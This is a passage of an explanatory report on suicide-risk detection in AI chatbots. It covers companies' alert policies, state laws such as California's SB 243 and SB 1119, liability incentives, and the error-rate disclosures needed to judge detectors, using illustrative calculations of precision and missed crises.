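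Risk can also rise and fall within a conversation, so one message shouldn't trigger a strong response that continues indefinitely. On Ash, a confirmed flag triggers closer monitoring of the chatbot's replies for up to five turns or until the session ends.

SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, describes three levels of response in its system: no action, crisis resources alongside a continuing conversation, and a fixed message that blocks the conversation when the risk is high. The fixed message prevents the chatbot from replying dangerously, but it also cuts off the conversation for the users in most danger. The Partnership on AI primer warns that ending a conversation and showing a crisis number may not be adequate support. SonderMind's description gives no error rates for the three levels.

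### What consent adds

Asking users in advance for permission to send alerts doesn't make a detector more accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of all users, it will also wrongly flag about 1% of those who agreed to alerts, unless they write differently from everyone else. But a false alert probably does less harm if the user chose who would receive it and knew it might happen.

A lower threshold is justified when false alarms do less harm. If an alert does twice as much good when it is needed as harm when it isn't, the threshold rule gives a threshold of 33%. If consent halves the harm, the threshold falls to 20%. The company could then alert more people's contacts and miss fewer crises among those who enrolled.

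Users who don't enrol in a feature like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact get no alert. Suppose 10% of users enrol, and they are as likely to be suicidal as other users. Only about 122 of the 1,218 justified alerts in the example could then go out, reaching 8% of the 1,500 people in crisis. False alerts would fall from ten to one, but precision would still be 99%.

People who never enrol may need help more than those who do. Someone with nobody to name as a contact can't take part, and Areias and colleagues describe social isolation as a well-established risk factor for suicidal thoughts. The feature also excludes workplace and university accounts, according to OpenAI's help page.

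The same page recommends that users talk to their contact before sending the invitation. This could make false alerts less alarming. A brother who knows that his sister is writing a novel about suicide can take that into account when an alert arrives, and he can still call her to check.

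## Who decides how many false alarms are acceptable?

The companies that run the largest chatbots mostly decide for themselves how many false alarms are acceptable. They choose what to detect, where to set the threshold and what happens after a flag. Several American states now require companies to detect suicidal thoughts in conversations with companion chatbots, but the laws in California, New York, Oregon and Washington set no limit on false alarms or missed crises.

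### What companies have announced

OpenAI justified its parental alerts by saying that a false alarm is better than silence. That shows which error the company considers worse, but not how much worse. It could hold the same view whether its system sent one false alert for every true one or 50.

In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would notify parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), a few searches within a short period trigger an alert. Meta chose this threshold after analysing how people search on Instagram and consulting its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. It accepted that it would sometimes notify parents without real cause, but warned that too many unnecessary alerts could make them less useful. The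 alerts became available to supervising parents worldwide in August.

Requiring several searches should prevent many false alarms, since a student who looks up suicide once for an essay won't trigger an alert. But it also misses a teenager in distress who searches once and stops. A false alarm here means that parents conclude from an alert that a teenager who is fine is in danger. The alert itself, which says that the teenager made the searches, is nearly always accurate.

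In July 2026 Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones. People review every flagged chat before an alert goes out, at least while Meta is improving its detection. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

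Meta's rule for ambiguous cases implies a minimum ratio between the benefit of a needed alert and the harm of an unneeded one. If "ambiguous" means a 50% chance that the teenager is at risk, Meta is acting as if the benefit is at least equal to the harm. If it means a 10% chance, Meta is acting as if the benefit is at least nine times the harm. Meta's announcement doesn't give a probability, so parents can't tell how many false alerts to expect.

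Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenage Meta AI user seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, no company appeared to do this for chatbot users in early 2026. Meta already does it for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025, or about 50 a day. It didn't report how many of those people were in danger. Even if every referral met the illustrative cut-off for police visits, a 33% chance of a true case, up to two thirds of them, or about 12,700, could have been unneeded.

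Google's stated policy is stricter towards the user. According to the February 2026 summary in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Gemini responds to a prompt that very likely involves self-harm by showing crisis resources and not continuing the conversation. The policy may be looser in practice, because the Gemini models that Nepal and colleagues tested in September kept replying to a simulated user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. The summary covers general-purpose chatbots, not companion apps such as Character.AI.

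None of the large chatbot companies appears to have published the precision of its detector on live conversations, or the share of crises it misses.

### What the laws require

New York was the first state to require such safeguards, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025). Since November 2025, companies offering AI companions there have had to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect them (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

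California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company can't offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it issued. Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws, which Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, set side by side with California's:

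| Law | In force from | Standard for detection | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing about detection |
| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | Its protocol and, from July 2027, the yearly number of referrals |
| Oregon | January 2027 | "Evidence-based methods" | Its protocol and the yearly number of referrals |
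| Washington | January 2027 | "Reasonable methods", covering eating disorders too | Its protocol and the yearly number of referrals |

A company might comply with any of these laws whether its detector's precision is 12% or 99%. The phrase "evidence-based methods" in SB 243 comes closest to an accuracy standard, but the law doesn't define it. A court might decide that the phrase requires a company to measure its detector's errors.

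It is also unclear which chatbots the laws cover. Gluck thinks California's definition, which includes any system capable of meeting a user's "social needs", may cover general assistants. New York's definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), available in full from AGORA, applies to systems that simulate a relationship and ask unprompted emotional questions, and it exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not covered.

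Other states are following. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Connecticut's law took effect in October and requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. Some of these laws may not last. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

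### California's rule for alerting parents

In September 2026 California added a law specifically about children, SB 1119. Its other name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The main duties begin in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to act if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. It must do at least one of two things:

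- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child about it
- give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline

A company can respond to a threat without alerting a parent, but it must try to notify one if it knows that the child has already seriously self-harmed.

An earlier version of the bill had a lower threshold. It would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a "substantial risk" that the child might suffer any of several kinds of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). By raising the threshold, legislators chose fewer alerts, and probably more missed crises, without specifying how many of either.

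The law also requires independent audits, with the first due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards, so they could ask for error rates. But the full reports are confidential, and the public will see only a high-level summary. The earlier version would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but the final text doesn't. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

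### What a count of referrals can reveal

The yearly count under SB 243 will probably be the first figure that many companies have to publish about their detectors. It can't reveal precision or missed crises. Suppose three companies each screen a million users in a week and refer 5,000 of them to a helpline:

| Company | Users in distress | Sensitivity | Correct referrals | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
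| A | 1,500 | 90% | 1,350 | 27% | 150 |
| B | 1,500 | 30% | 450 | 9% | 1,050 |
| C | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 90% | 500 |

All three companies would report the same number, but company B misses seven times as many people as company A, and company C's referrals are ten times as likely to be correct as company B's.

A referral count can sometimes establish a minimum number of errors. If only 1,500 users are in distress, no more than 1,500 of the 5,000 referrals can be correct, so precision is at most 30%. If the company had issued only 1,000 referrals, it would have missed at least 500 people. But both calculations depend on the number of users in distress, which SB 243 doesn't require companies to estimate. The report can include "only" the referral count and the company's protocols, so it omits even the total number of users.

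The law also counts notifications, not people, so a total of 5,000 could mean one referral each for 5,000 users or 20 each for 250. If the count fell from one year to the next, the cause could be better specificity, a higher threshold, fewer users, less distress or more concealment.

The count would still be useful in extreme cases. If the operator of a chatbot with millions of users reported only a few dozen referrals, regulators would have good reason to suspect that the detector was missing nearly everyone it was meant to find.

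An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required companies to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Comparing detections with referrals could have shown how many flags got no response, which is also a question in the Raine case. The comparison wouldn't have shown which flags were correct or which users the detector missed, though the audits might have.

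### Does liability encourage too many alerts?

A family can sue a company for failing to prevent a death, but hardly anyone would sue over an unneeded banner. SB 243 has a similar imbalance. Failing to refer users may violate the law, and someone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000, but the law doesn't prohibit unneeded referrals.

How far the risk of lawsuits pushes a company towards over-alerting depends on what each response costs. Suppose that one missed crisis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $10 million, and that any response would have prevented the lawsuit. Responding to a crisis then saves the company $100 on average. If a banner costs one cent and a human review costs $5, the company saves money by showing the banner to anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of being in crisis, and by reviewing anyone with more than a 5% chance.

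These figures are invented, but they show how liability could lead a company to display a great many banners and do not enough careful reviews. In the ChatGPT example, even an unflagged user has about a 0.015% chance of being a true case, so the company would save money by showing the banner to everyone. But it would review too few conversations, because its 5% cut-off is well above the 1% used earlier to illustrate what is best for users.

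The timing of the alerts fits the idea that lawsuits matter. OpenAI introduced parental alerts a month after the Raines sued. Meta announced its search alerts while defending itself in two trials over harm to young people, according to The Record's *Instagram to start alerting parents when children search for terms*. But companies also had other reasons to act. Lawsuits also don't seem to have led to a large number of alerts, since ChatGPT sent the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers very few.

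Liability can also discourage detection. The Raines' complaint uses OpenAI's flags as evidence that the company could have known about the danger. A company that had never scanned the messages would have left no such record. SB 1119 may create a similar incentive, because the duty to notify a parent or connect the child to a helpline begins only when the company "determines" there is a credible and imminent threat. A company that rarely makes that determination will rarely have to do either, although the law separately requires a crisis protocol.

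Privacy law also discourages over-alerting, especially when people read the conversations. JD Supra warns that a company can comply with every disclosure rule in SB 243 and still face a class action under federal wiretap law if it records conversations without proper consent. The students' suit against the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, challenges monitoring more directly, but it may not be much of a guide for chatbot companies, because the constitutional limits on searches that apply to a public school district don't generally apply to private companies.

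Under SB 1119, a family might also be able to sue a company over an alert if the company notified a parent despite a risk of serious harm to the child, and the child was hurt as a result.

Losing customers could matter more than any of these laws. If one wrongly flagged user in 1,000 cancelled a subscription worth $240 a year, each false flag would cost the company an average of 24 cents, plus the cent for the banner. The cut-off for showing a banner would rise from 0.01% to about 0.25%, which is above the base rate of 0.15%, so showing it to everyone would no longer be worth the cost. Most people wouldn't cancel over a banner, but complaints about ChatGPT's safety router suggest that some might if the company kept changing the model that answers them.

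### The attempt to agree on common guidance

Partnership on AI has been trying to get companies and clinicians to agree on how chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm. In March 2026 it held a two-day workshop for more than 50 people, including staff from leading AI companies and mental health organisations, and people who had been suicidal or had self-harmed. *AI and Suicide Prevention* began as reading for that workshop.

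Participants broadly agreed that it isn't good enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria. They made common benchmarks a near-term priority and called for shared best practices on assessing risk and supporting users. They also discussed a neutral organisation that could hold sensitive conversation data and make it available to researchers.

Of these ideas, the neutral organisation would do the most to reveal false alarms. A benchmark could show which detector does best on a shared set of test messages, but precision also depends on the traffic each chatbot receives. Researchers with access to conversations from several companies could apply one definition of a true case to all of them. But the companies would have to hand over the data, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* notes that legal and competitive concerns already limit what they share.

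The workshop produced a list of priorities rather than a standard, and the published list doesn't include an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed crises. Partnership on AI plans more detailed guidance, and did not initially focus on enforcement or liability. OpenAI hosted the workshop, and Anthropic and Meta took part. The companies' involvement may make the guidance more practical, but they also have an interest in keeping it undemanding.

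### What outsiders would need to know

To judge whether a company has made a reasonable choice, an outsider would need at least:

1. the number of users screened in a stated period, and the number who got each response
2. the number of flags that people checked for accuracy, and how the company selected them
3. the precision at each response level, with the definition of a true case
4. an estimate of missed crises, based partly on a random sample of unflagged users
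5. a margin of error for each estimate

A disclosure like this could be short. Take the earlier system in which a classifier triggers a banner, a verifier decides which flags people review, and the reviewers decide whether to alert a relative. Suppose a company used it on 1.2 billion users for a week, and independent clinicians then checked 1,000 random cases at each level:

| Response | People per week | Correct in the sample | 95% confidence interval for precision |
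|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 13.7 million | 125 of 1,000 | 11% to 15% |
| Human review | 1.9 million | 871 of 1,000 | 85% to 89% |
| Alert to a relative | 1.5 million | 992 of 1,000 | 98.4% to 99.6% |

Estimating missed crises takes more work. Suppose the clinicians also read a week of messages from 100,000 random unflagged users and find eight who showed explicit signs of suicidal intent. That implies the classifier misses about 95,000 people a week (95% confidence interval 41,000 to 187,000), which would put its sensitivity between about 90% and 98%. At five minutes per user, the reading would take four people about a year, which a large company could easily afford. The company would also need to sample the flags that its verifier and reviewers dismissed, since some of those people were in crisis too.

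The loss of privacy is harder to dismiss, because clinicians would read the messages of nearly 100,000 people who had shown no sign of suicidal intent. The company could limit the sample to users who had agreed to share their conversations, or use stratified sampling to read fewer conversations, but either could make the estimate less reliable.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep such figures private. If a company announced that its detector missed 95,000 suicidal people a week, a bereaved family's lawyers would quote the number in court, even if a competitor that had never measured its own misses was doing worse. A law that required every large company to publish the same figures would remove much of the disadvantage of going first. SB 243 doesn't require this, and it limits what the state report may contain, so a company willing to disclose more would have to publish it elsewhere.
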